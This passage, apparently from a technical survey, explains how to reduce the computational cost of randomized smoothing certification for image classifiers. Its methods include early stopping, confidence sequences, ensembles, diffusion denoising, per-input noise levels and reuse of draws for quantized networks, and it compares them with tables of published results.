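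RCP1 guarantees robustness only on average over photographs and noise. One photograph's β can drop from 0.6 to 0.4 under an attack of length 0.25 at a sigma of 0.5, while easier photographs keep the average above 90%. The noise must also be fresh, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the coverage. RCP1's sets vary more from run to run than BinCP's, so the same photograph may get two labels in one run and five in the next.

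The same approach works for pixels if the user wants to limit an average error. Zargarbashi and colleagues marked the areas of Cityscapes photographs that might contain a pedestrian, aiming to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Guaranteeing this against attacks of length 0.06 took one draw per photograph and enlarged the marked area from 19% to 25% of the photograph. Pedestrians filled only 1.6%. Unlike SegCertify, this method does not certify individual pixels.

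In 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues developed this kind of average guarantee into a substitute for certificates that takes less computation, again with one draw per photograph at deployment. Park and colleagues also use conformal calibration, but to turn a surrogate's predictions into certified radii.

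## Can sampling stop early?

Sampling can stop early if the user only wants to know whether an input is safe up to a radius chosen in advance. On CIFAR-10, this reduces the average number of draws from the usual 100,000 to between about 500 and 4,000, at the same alpha. The reduction is much smaller if the user wants the largest safe radius for each input. A few inputs still take far more draws than the average, and an attacker can create such inputs.

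### The waste in a fixed n

To certify a preset radius r, the program has to show that p_A is above the threshold Φ(r/sigma), which is 0.691 for a radius of half of sigma. CERTIFY makes all 100,000 draws even if the first 50 leave almost no doubt about the result. If all 50 return "penguin", p_A is almost certainly above the threshold, because a p_A of 0.691 would produce such a run about once in 100 million tries. If only 10 of the 50 return "penguin", the photograph almost certainly can't be certified to this radius.

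Voráček points out that a fixed n can also be too small. If the vote after 100,000 draws is just short of the level required for the certificate, the program can't make more draws and test again, because the first test used all of alpha.

### Why the program can't just watch the votes

Recomputing the Clopper-Pearson bound after every draw and stopping once it passes the threshold breaks the guarantee. Each bound has its own chance of being too high, so every extra check is another chance to stop on a wrong one.

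Suppose that p_A is exactly one half, so any certificate is false. If the program computes the bound once, after 100,000 draws, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If it computes the bound after every draw, the chance rises to about 3%, by a standard approximation for random walks. With no limit on the number of draws, a false certificate is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the vote share eventually differs from p_A by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

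### Testing in stages

The simplest valid method allows a few looks and divides alpha among them. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, call their version CertifyAdp. For a preset radius r and s stages, it does the following:

1. It makes 100 draws and picks the most common label.
2. It makes a fresh batch of draws, 100 in the first stage, and computes a lower bound on p_A at a failure probability of alpha/s. If this bound is above the threshold, it certifies the radius.
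3. Otherwise it computes an upper bound on p_A. If this bound is below the threshold, it abstains, since more draws would almost certainly not help.
4. If neither bound settles the matter, it moves on to a larger batch of 1,000 draws, then 10,000, then 120,000. After the last batch it abstains.

Each of the four stages can produce a false certificate with probability at most alpha/4, so the total probability is at most alpha. The upper bounds have a separate failure probability, beta, also 0.001 in most of the experiments. A wrong upper bound makes an input lose its certificate but can't create a false one.

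The last batch has 120,000 draws instead of 100,000 to make up for the smaller share of alpha. A unanimous vote then certifies almost exactly the same radius as in CERTIFY.

The table shows when CIFAR-10 images left the procedure, for an ordinary noise-trained network at a sigma of 0.25.

| Draws in the stage | Images finished, radius 0.25 | Images finished, radius 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75.4% | 48.8% |
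| 1,000 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| 120,000 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Average draws per image | 4,900 | 16,900 |

At radius 0.25, CertifyAdp used a twentieth of the usual draws, and certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. Nearly three quarters of those draws went to the 3% of images that reached the last stage. At radius 0.75, which is 3 sigma, it still needed a sixth of the usual draws. Certifying that radius at alpha/4 takes more than 6,000 draws even when the vote is unanimous, so the first two stages can reject images but can't certify any.

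Adding stages increased the saving in these tests. At radius 0.25, it was 10-fold with two stages, 17-fold with three and 20-fold with four. But each added stage reduces the alpha available to the others, and an image that needs 1,500 draws still has to use the full batch of 10,000.

CertifyAdp discards the votes from earlier stages, which isn't necessary. The overall failure probability is at most the sum of the tests' failure probabilities, even if the tests share draws, so the program could pool all votes so far. The gain would be small because each batch is about ten times as large as the one before.

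### Choosing n from a pilot sample

A user who wants a radius for each input, and not just a yes or no, can let a small pilot sample decide how many draws are worth making. In Input-Specific Sampling, a method from Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, the user states how much radius the program may give up compared with a full run of 100,000 draws. Before any input arrives, the program tabulates the smallest sufficient n for each possible vote share, which takes less than a second. For each input it then does the following:

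1. It makes 1,000 pilot draws, picks the most common label and computes an interval for p_A.
2. It looks up n at both ends of the interval and takes the larger value.
3. It makes the remaining draws, counts all votes including those from the pilot, and computes the usual lower bound and radius.

On 500 ImageNet photographs at a sigma of 1.0, Input-Specific Sampling cut the running time from 962 minutes to 250 when it was allowed to lose up to 0.05 of each photograph's certified radius. It used an average of about 26,000 draws per photograph, and the average radius was 0.958, against about 0.975 for the full run. Giving every photograph 26,000 draws would have taken just as long, but the average radius would have fallen to 0.917, and one photograph's radius would have shrunk by 0.35. On CIFAR-10, the same permitted loss cut the number of draws to about a fifth.

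Most of the draws go to the photographs with the most consistent votes, because the radius depends most on n when p_A is close to 1. At a sigma of 1.0, a photograph with a unanimous vote needs about 82,000 draws to stay within 0.05 of its full radius, while one with a p_A of 0.60 needs about 4,000, before any allowance for the pilot's uncertainty. On ImageNet, this allocation still correctly certified 13.4% of photographs at radius 3.5, which is beyond the largest radius that 26,000 draws can certify, but certified accuracy at radius 0 was 40.6% instead of 41.0%.

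The certificate isn't strictly valid at the stated alpha, because the pilot votes both determine n and count towards the final bound. The distortion is probably small when the pilot makes up a few percent of the draws. A program could remove it by excluding the pilot votes from the final count, which would add 1,000 draws per photograph.

### Confidence sequences

Voráček avoids having to choose n by using a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after every draw. The probability that all of these intervals contain p_A is at least 1 − alpha, so sampling can stop at any point and for any reason without invalidating the guarantee. For a preset radius, sampling stops once the whole interval lies above or below the threshold.

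His first construction uses a union bound, like the staged method, but has no last stage. The program computes a new interval when the number of draws reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, using all the votes so far. The k-th interval may fail with probability

alpha / (k × (k + 1))

These shares are alpha/2, alpha/6, alpha/12 and so on, so their total never exceeds alpha, however long the program runs. Between checks, the program keeps the last interval, which is still valid but wider than necessary.

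Checking only when the number of draws doubles keeps the shares of alpha from shrinking too fast. After 131,072 draws the program has made only 17 checks, and the last one gets 1/306 of alpha. The number of draws needed depends on the logarithm of alpha, so this small share raises that number by a factor of only about 1.8. If the program checked after every draw, the shares would have to shrink at least about as fast as one over the number of draws. In his experiments, Voráček checked each time the number of draws had grown by 10% and used slightly different shares.

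The second construction imagines a gambler who bets on the votes. To test whether p_A could equal some value p, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and plays at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability:

1. Before each draw, the gambler estimates the probability of a penguin vote as q = (H + 0.5) / (t + 1), where H is the number of penguin votes in the t draws so far.
2. The gambler stakes the fraction q of the wealth on "penguin" and the rest on "not penguin".
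3. A penguin vote multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).
4. If the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha, the program rules out p.

If p is the true probability, the expected wealth after the next draw equals the present wealth, because p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) is 1. Ville's inequality says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/alpha is at most alpha, however long the game lasts. For example, if gamblers start with a wealth of 1 and quit on reaching 1,000, their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in a thousand can reach 1,000.

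If p is wrong, the gambler's estimate q approaches the true probability and the wealth grows exponentially. Without the 0.5 added in step 1, a gambler who had seen only penguin votes would bet everything on "penguin" and lose it all at the first chihuahua vote.

The program needs a separate game for every possible p, but the stakes don't depend on p, so one record of the bets serves for all of them. The logarithm of the wealth in the game for p is

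(sum of the logarithms of the estimates given to the votes that occurred) − H × ln(p) − (t − H) × ln(1 − p)

This is a convex function of p, so the remaining values of p form an interval, and a binary search finds its endpoints. For a single preset radius, the program can compute in advance how many votes are needed after each number of draws, and then simply compare counts.

With a threshold of 0.691 and an alpha of 0.001, the betting method certifies after 25 unanimous votes. A test with a fixed number of draws needs 19. The betting method needs six more because it lets the user check the result after every draw.

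*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends confidence sequences to soft scores. It subtracts the best rival's score from the leading class's score in each draw and tracks the average of this margin. The result is conservative because the best rival may be a different class in each draw, and the average of the best rivals' scores is at least as high as any one rival's average.

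### How much stopping early saves

Voráček compared his two methods with the four-stage scheme of Horváth and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with sigma set to 1.0 and alpha to 0.001. The task was to determine whether an image could be certified to a preset radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stages, average draws | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union bound, average draws | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
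| Betting, average draws | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Stages, seconds per image | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Union bound, seconds per image | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Betting, seconds per image | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Betting used 40% to 73% fewer draws than stages, but the advantage depends on the network. When Voráček retrained the model and repeated the experiment, betting averaged 2,206, 1,665 and 3,932 draws, which is 17% to 47% fewer than stages. Stopping early by either method therefore accounts for most of the reduction from 100,000 draws.

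A comparison by Park and colleagues found much smaller savings. With a limit of 10,000 draws per CIFAR-10 image at a sigma of 0.25, a pilot method like Chen and colleagues' used 5,883 draws on average. A second method, which stops when it predicts that further draws would change the radius by less than 1%, used 7,281. On the other three datasets, the two methods saved 25% to 45% of the draws.

These methods had a harder task than Voráček's. They estimated each image's radius to within about 1% of what the full 10,000 draws would give, whereas Voráček's methods only had to determine whether p_A was above or below a threshold. When all of an image's draws agree, the threshold question is settled quickly, but the certifiable radius keeps growing with every further draw.

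The scaling law that Seferis and colleagues derived for the average radius predicts savings of about this size. At an alpha of 0.001, it predicts that about 7,200 draws certify an average radius within 1% of that certified by 10,000 draws, and that about 2,800 draws come within 5%. When Park and colleagues relaxed the tolerance to 5%, the average numbers of draws were 2,373 and 2,758.

The second method was inspired by Voráček's work but doesn't use his confidence sequences. It checks the votes up to ten times and then applies an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, so its certificates aren't strictly valid. Park and colleagues also computed the certificates at an alpha of 0.25, far more lenient than the usual 0.001.

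### The expected number of draws

The betting game also shows how many draws a decision takes. Suppose that a gambler knows the true p_A and plays at the odds for the threshold, p₀. The best strategy is to stake the fraction p_A on "penguin" each time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows per draw by an average of

KL(p_A, p₀) = p_A × ln(p_A / p₀) + (1 − p_A) × ln((1 − p_A) / (1 − p₀))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell a coin with probability p_A from one with probability p₀. The program can decide when the logarithm of the wealth reaches ln(1/alpha), so the expected number of draws is about

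n ≈ ln(1/alpha) / KL(p_A, p₀)

Abraham Wald's 1940s theory of sequential tests shows that no procedure with equally small error probabilities can use noticeably fewer runs on average. The table gives the formula's results for a radius of half of sigma, with a threshold of 0.691 and error probabilities of 0.001 in both directions.

| True p_A | Expected draws | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 87 | no certificate |
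| 0.60 | 370 | no certificate |
| 0.68 | 22,600 | no certificate |
| 0.70 | 40,200 | certificate |
| 0.75 | 830 | certificate |
| 0.80 | 230 | certificate |
| 0.95 | 33 | certificate |
| 1.00 | 19 | certificate |

In practice, p_A is unknown and has to be estimated from the votes. Voráček's betting method takes roughly 40 draws when p_A is 0.95 and roughly 70,000 when it is 0.70.

Near the threshold, KL is approximately (p_A − p₀)² / (2p₀(1 − p₀)). The number of draws therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap between p_A and p₀. The same rule holds for choosing a label, except that the gap there is the top label's lead over the runner-up. A photograph with a p_A of 0.70 is easy to label but very hard to certify to a radius of half of sigma.

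A unanimous vote needs about 300 draws to certify a radius of 2 sigma and 100,000 to certify 3.81 sigma. Stopping early can't lower these numbers, so it saves no draws on photographs certified at the usual maximum radius.

### Stopping early when only the label matters

For a prediction between two possible labels, the threshold is one half. At an alpha of 0.001, the betting method can then identify the more likely label after 13 unanimous votes, compared with 11 for PREDICT. Stopping early therefore saves the betting method up to 87 of the usual 100 draws.

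Early stopping saves nothing if the budget is already small. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) studies systems that ask a language model the same question about ten times and take the most common answer. The paper's stopping rule remains valid however often one checks it and allows for an unlimited number of possible answers, but it can't stop before 53 samples, even at a lenient failure probability of 0.05.

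### Uneven running times

Early stopping makes the time per answer depend on how close p_A is to the threshold, whereas a fixed n takes about the same time for every answer. The four-stage scheme can stop after 200 draws, including the 100 that pick the label, or continue to 131,200. At 1.1 milliseconds per draw, it takes from 0.2 to 144 seconds per photograph, compared with 110 seconds for an ordinary CERTIFY run.

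This hardly matters to someone who certifies a whole test set overnight. Voráček filled each batch with noisy copies of several undecided images, so the graphics card stayed busy when one image was decided. But a system that must answer each request within a deadline can't rely on the average.

The average number of draws depends on the limit at which the program stops without a decision. If the p_A values are spread evenly around the threshold, a program without a limit on n has an infinite expected number of draws, because the number needed rises faster near the threshold than the share of photographs there falls. With a limit, the average number of draws for photographs near the threshold grows with the square root of the limit. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a million therefore multiplies that average by about ten, and the only gain is a decision on photographs very close to the threshold.

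### Attacks on the running time

An attacker can exploit this by moving a photograph's p_A towards the threshold, without having to change the label or defeat the certificate. The table uses the worst-case formula for an attack's effect on p_A. Its example is a penguin photograph with a p_A of 0.80 at a sigma of 0.5, which the program tries to certify to a radius of 0.25.

| Length of the attack | Worst-case p_A | Expected draws |
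| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.800 | 230 |
| 0.10 | 0.739 | 1,240 |
| 0.15 | 0.706 | 14,000 |
| 0.17 | 0.692 | 9 million |

A real network may be less sensitive than this worst case. But the attacker may not need to alter anything, since some ordinary photographs already lie near the threshold and the attacker can submit one of them repeatedly. The response time could help the attacker find them, because a slow answer means p_A is close to the threshold.

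A limit on n restricts how many draws an attack can cause. With a limit of 100,000, an attacked photograph takes as many draws as it would under CERTIFY, but that is still more than 400 times what the operator expected for this penguin. An operator who bought hardware for the average load could run out of capacity after a few such requests.

If the program reaches its limit, it can return whatever radius the current interval supports instead of abstaining, because a confidence sequence is valid after any number of draws. After 1,000 draws with 70% penguin votes, the betting method can't yet certify half of sigma, but it can certify 0.33 sigma. With a lower limit on n, photographs near the threshold therefore get a smaller certified radius rather than no certificate.

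## Does a better base model save draws?

A better base model can save draws if the program stops sampling as soon as it has determined whether it can certify the input at a preset radius. This saves computation only if the number of draws falls by a larger factor than the computation per draw rises, and in published tests this often doesn't happen. If the number of draws is fixed, a better model saves no draws, but it certifies more inputs to larger radii.

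### Fewer draws against dearer draws

Suppose a certificate requires a p_A above 0.90, which corresponds to a radius of 1.28 sigma, and alpha is 0.001. By the formula for stopping early, a photograph with a p_A of 0.93 takes about 1,250 draws on average, and one with a p_A of 0.96 takes about 270. A model that raises p_A from 0.93 to 0.96 therefore reduces total compute if each draw takes less than about 4.6 times as much compute as before. If each draw takes three times as much, the total falls by about a third.

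The break-even point depends heavily on where the photograph starts. The table applies the same improvement of 0.03 to four photographs.

| p_A, old model | p_A, better model | Draws, old model | Draws, better model | Break-even cost per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 560 | 3,300 | 0.17 times |
| 0.91 | 0.94 | 12,100 | 680 | 18 times |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 1,250 | 270 | 4.6 times |
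| 0.96 | 0.99 | 270 | 97 | 2.8 times |

Neither model can certify the photograph at 0.85, but the better model moves it closer to the threshold, so the program needs six times as many draws before it stops without a certificate.

If the user wants the largest radius instead of a yes-or-no answer, a better model usually helps more than extra draws. Increasing p_A from 0.90 to 0.93 raises the limit on the radius from 1.28 sigma to 1.48 sigma, which extra draws cannot do.

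### Training with noise

Training the network with noise is the way to make votes more consistent that takes the least compute, because it happens once and each draw takes as long as before. Without it, smoothing barely works. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise but suits attacks measured by the sum of all pixel changes. At a radius of 0.5 by that measure, a network trained only on clean images reached 12.8% certified accuracy, little better than guessing among ten classes. The same method with a noise-trained network reached 60.4%.

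Better training methods also reduce the number of draws. Consistency training, for example, penalises a network when its scores for different noisy copies of an image disagree. In the staged tests by Horváth and colleagues, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 60.0% to 66.0% and cut the average number of draws from 4,900 to 2,900. Training took 3.3 hours on one graphics card instead of 1.7, but by their timings, faster certification makes up for the extra training time after about 10,000 images.

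At radius 0.75, the same training raised certified accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4%, but the average number of draws also rose, from 16,900 to 18,800. More images now qualified for a certificate, which takes thousands of draws at that radius.

### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several networks on each noisy copy and averages their raw class scores. The networks can share a design and training method and differ only in the random numbers used in training.

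Horváth and colleagues explain the benefit through the margin, which is the leading label's score minus a rival's score. The margin changes from one noisy copy to the next, and a draw returns the leading label when its margin over every rival is positive. Averaging k networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but reduces its variance to a fraction

(1 + ζ × (k − 1)) / k

of the variance for one network. Here ζ is the correlation between the networks' scores. If the networks were independent, ten of them would leave a tenth of the variance. Real networks make similar mistakes, so the fraction never falls below ζ. With a smaller variance and a positive mean, fewer draws have a negative margin, and p_A rises. If the mean margin is negative, so that the networks on average prefer a wrong label, averaging makes them prefer it more consistently.

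The next table applies this to the photograph with a p_A of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.90. It assumes a margin with a bell-shaped distribution, a single rival and, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5.

| Networks (k) | Variance left | p_A | Expected draws | Total network runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0.930 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.956 | 320 | 650 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.965 | 230 | 690 |
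| 5 | 60% | 0.972 | 180 | 890 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.977 | 150 | 1,500 |

Using two or three networks nearly halves the computation in this example, but using ten increases it. Horváth and colleagues found that measured accuracy levels off similarly, with three to five networks giving most of the improvement.

Each draw takes k times as much compute with k networks as with one. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 draws each took 4.1 hours with one 110-layer network and 41 hours with ten. One way to reduce this is to rank the networks by accuracy on noisy images and run the best few first. If the first K agree on the label, the program averages their scores and skips the rest. The certificate remains valid because the smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, and the networks and stopping rule together form one, since the rule depends only on the current noisy copy.

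With ten networks and K set to 5, the rule made certification 1.6 times as fast, and the average certified radius stayed at 0.583. With K set to 2, it was 3.3 times as fast, and the radius fell to 0.576, compared with 0.546 for a single network.

The table covers ensembles combined with staged sampling, for Consistency-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 0.25. The times are calculated from the hours above and the speed-ups that Horváth and colleagues measured.

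| Base classifier | Radius | Certified accuracy | Average draws | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 0.25 | 66.0% | 2,900 | 0.9 |
| Ten networks | 0.25 | 70.4% | 1,500 | 4.4 |
| Ten networks, K = 5 | 0.25 | 70.4% | 1,800 | 4.4 |
| One network | 0.75 | 46.4% | 18,800 | 5.5 |
| Ten networks | 0.75 | 52.0% | 17,600 | 51 |
| Ten networks, K = 5 | 0.75 | 52.0% | 17,600 | 29 |

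At best, an ensemble of ten networks halved the number of draws, so even with the stopping rule it took about five times as long as one network. The paper's headline speed-up of 67 times is relative to the same ensemble using 100,000 draws per image. The ensemble did raise certified accuracy by four to six percentage points over one network.

More draws from a single network would not have had the same effect. At a sigma of 0.5, a network with ordinary noise training had an average certified radius of 0.535 with 100,000 draws. A million draws raised it to 0.552, while ten networks with 100,000 draws each, the same number of network runs, raised it to 0.648. For Consistency-trained networks, the two options gave almost equal averages, 0.752 and 0.756, but helped different images. The million draws certified 14.6% of images to radius 2.0, which is beyond the largest radius that 100,000 draws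 can certify. The ensemble certified more images at every radius below that limit.

A more consistent base classifier can also need less compute per draw. With ordinary noise training at a sigma of 0.25, three 20-layer networks together certified 66.0% of images to radius 0.25, compared with 60.0% for one 110-layer network, and took about 60% as long. They also certified more images at radii 0.5 and 0.75. A few small networks are therefore worth trying before a large one.

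Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training, which *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) raises as an objection. They are still used, and *CEAR* (2026) certifies an ensemble with essentially the same procedure as CERTIFY.

### Removing the noise first

A user who already has a good ordinary classifier may not want to retrain it on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead adds a second network that removes the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

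Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by predicting the clean image from copies with many different amounts of noise. At step t, such a model expects an input of the form

√a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where the number a falls as t grows. The user therefore looks for the step at which (1 − a)/a equals sigma², multiplies the noisy copy by √a and passes it to the model.

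Carlini and colleagues used publicly available models without retraining them and certified 71% of ImageNet photographs to radius 0.5, using 10,000 draws each. The best earlier result was 57%. At radius 3.0 they certified only 13%, against 23% for the best specially trained system. They suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the photograph and that supports a wrong label. Part of the gain at small radii comes from the size of the models, which had 857 million parameters in total, and from a classifier trained on additional data.

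A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of steps. Each step predicts the clean image and then mixes fresh noise back in. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first prediction, so each draw needs only one pass through the denoiser. The result is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. Running all the steps gives sharper images, but they are less often recognisable as the original object because the noise added at each step destroys information about it.

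More denoising steps can help if they add no noise. With a deterministic method that runs the denoiser 35 times, a standard classifier recognised 53.8% of noisy CIFAR-10 images at a sigma of 1.0, up from 35.8% with one pass. But a stronger classifier reached 50.8% with one pass and only 54.0% with 35. A better classifier therefore achieves most of this improvement with less computation.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, compared how long these methods take per ImageNet photograph on an A800 graphics card. The last three columns show certified accuracy.

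| Base classifier | Draws | Seconds | Milliseconds per draw | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise-trained network | 100,000 | 80 | 0.8 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Ensemble of three | 100,000 | 240 | 2.4 | 57% | 45% | 29% |
| One-step denoising | 10,000 | 232 | 23 | 61% | 41% | 21% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes per draw | 10,000 | 335 | 34 | 62% | 36% | 22% |
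| DensePure, 5 votes per draw | 10,000 | 3,140 | 314 | 65% | 38% | 18% |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 63% | 45% | 27% |
| rRCM-B | 100,000 | 53 | 0.5 | 63% | 46% | 28% |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 101 | 1.0 | 64% | 51% | 33% |

One-step denoising makes a draw about 29 times as expensive as a draw from the noise-trained network. Few photographs lie close enough to a threshold for fewer draws to make up for that. The denoiser is useful because it certifies photographs that the plain network cannot, and because it spares the user the retraining. (Its 61% at radius 0.5 is below the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported because Lei and colleagues paired it with a smaller classifier.)

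*DiffSmooth* (2023) and DensePure label several versions of each denoised copy and take a majority vote. DensePure also uses several denoising steps. It took over 13 times as long as one-step denoising, and its accuracy was less than four percentage points higher at radius 0.5 and lower at the larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that repeated denoising is slow and lets errors accumulate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still uses many steps, starting from pure noise and steering the diffusion model towards the photograph, and its certificate covers the whole sequence.

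Lei and colleagues propose a model, rRCM, that learns to handle noise during training, so it can label a noisy copy of an image in a single pass without a separate denoiser. They first train a network to give similar internal representations to copies of an image at neighbouring noise levels, and then fine-tune it to predict labels. With 10,000 draws, rRCM was 39 times as fast as one-step denoising and more accurate at each of these radii. Its speed advantage over the noise-trained network is less certain, because Lei and colleagues attribute it to more efficient software.

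In the rRCM rows, increasing the number of draws from 10,000 to 100,000 took nine times as long and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 0.4 percentage points. Switching to the deeper network then doubled the running time and raised accuracy by another 5.6 points.

### A different sigma for each input

The sigma that gives the largest certified radius varies from photograph to photograph, so it is tempting to choose it separately for each one.

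*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that simply choosing sigma for each photograph can break the guarantee, because the program may choose a different sigma for the attacked photograph. Some earlier schemes store the sigma assigned to each region of inputs as they go, which makes an answer depend on earlier photographs and prevents parallel processing. Another limits how fast sigma can change between inputs, but so strictly that sigma can hardly vary.

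Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate holds if sigma stays constant within the certified radius. Their method guarantees this with a second smoothed classifier whose "labels" are the permitted values of sigma:

1. The program adds strong noise to the photograph, takes a vote on whether to use a sigma of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change.
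2. It runs CERTIFY on the photograph with the chosen sigma.
3. It returns the label and the smaller of the two radii.

Each certification uses half of alpha. With 10,000 draws per certification, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an RTX 4090, 60% more than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing with a one-step denoiser. The time less than doubled because the network that chooses sigma is smaller than the classifier.

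An older method, Multiscale, tries the largest sigma first and moves to a smaller one if it can't certify the image. It averaged 20.2 seconds per image, but an image that needed all three rounds took 42.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigma fixed at 0.25 | 14.1 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sigma fixed at 0.5 | 14.1 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
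| Sigma fixed at 1.0 | 14.1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 20.2 | 76.5% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 22.6 | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that their method beats Multiscale at most radii and covers small and large radii with one system. But a fixed sigma of 0.5 has higher certified accuracy up to radius 1.25 and takes less time, even though it did not receive the fine-tuning that the last two methods did. On ImageNet, a fixed sigma of 0.5 was ahead at every reported radius up to 1.5, and 1.0 was ahead at radius 2.0. A user who knows which radius matters is therefore better off choosing one sigma for it and saving the 60%.

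Choosing between models can take less computation than choosing between noise levels. The system from Horváth and colleagues hands some photographs to an unprotected network. It selects them by how concentrated the smoothed network's scores are, so the same runs can be used for both the choice and the label. The unprotected network runs only once per photograph, which adds almost no computation even if the network is large. On ImageNet, one setting raised ordinary accuracy from 57% to 80% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 42% to 28%.

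## Can past computation or a formula replace the draws?

If the user has already certified the same input on a nearly identical network, past computation can replace many of the draws without weakening the certificate. For a new input, a surrogate (a model or formula that predicts the outcome of the draws) can reduce thousands of network runs to between one and about a hundred. But none of the three surrogates below gives the same guarantee as ordinary sampling, and two of them return radii that conflict with the results of real draws.

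### Reusing the draws of an earlier version

Engineers often alter a trained network so that it runs on a phone or a smaller graphics card. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. The altered network usually gives the same label as the original, but the original's certificates don't apply to it.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, avoid starting again from scratch by measuring how often the two networks disagree. Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that they give different labels to the same noisy copy. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote away from the leading label, so the altered network's top-class probability is at least the original's minus ζ. If L is the original's lower bound on p_A, the altered network has a certified radius of

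sigma × Φ⁻¹(L − ζ)

The procedure has four steps:

1. While certifying the original network, the program stores the winning label, the bound L, the label from each draw and the random seeds that produced the noise.
2. It recreates some of the noisy copies from their seeds and runs only the altered network on them.
3. It counts the disagreements with the stored labels and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, ζ.
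4. If L − ζ is above one half, it returns the stored label and the radius above. Otherwise it abstains.

This saves draws because estimating a probability near zero takes fewer draws than estimating one near 0.5 to the same precision. Ugare and colleagues calculate an example in which estimating a probability of 0.05 takes 41,500 draws and estimating a probability of 0.5 equally precisely takes 216,900.

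Suppose the original network gave "penguin" 80,000 of 100,000 votes, so L is 0.796. If the altered network classifies 5 of 1,000 noisy copies differently from the original, ζ is about 0.016 and the certified radius is 0.77 sigma. Certifying the altered network directly with 1,000 draws, 80% of them classified as "penguin", would give 0.71 sigma, and reaching 0.77 sigma would take about 3,400 draws.

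Reuse doesn't help when the votes are almost unanimous, because p_A is then as easy to estimate as the disagreement. If all votes agree and the two networks never differ in 1,000 draws, subtraction gives a bound of 0.9930 and direct certification gives 0.9938. The program therefore certifies the altered network directly if L is above a cut-off (0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet).

The certificate is as sound as an ordinary one. It can be false only if L is too high or ζ is too low, so its failure probability is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds, which was 0.002 in the experiments. This holds even though both bounds use the same noise. Ugare and colleagues also allowed ordinary certification a failure probability of 0.002 to keep the comparison fair.

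For 500 CIFAR-10 images and a network with 8-bit weights, reuse cut the time from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours at the same average certified radius. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 27.8 hours to 22.5 at one average radius and from 53.9 to 40.6 at a larger one. The next table gives average speed-ups from a smaller experiment, which used 10,000 draws on the original network and 100 to 1,000 on the altered one.

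| Network and data | sigma | 16-bit weights | 5% of weights pruned | 20% of weights pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 times | 1.35 times | 1.04 times |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 3.02 times | 2.70 times | 1.63 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.19 times | 0.87 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.0 | 2.04 times | 1.87 times | 1.01 times |

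Stronger noise increases the gain from reuse because fewer images have nearly unanimous votes. Heavy pruning removes the gain because the original and pruned networks disagree more often. On ImageNet, heavy pruning made reuse slower than starting again.

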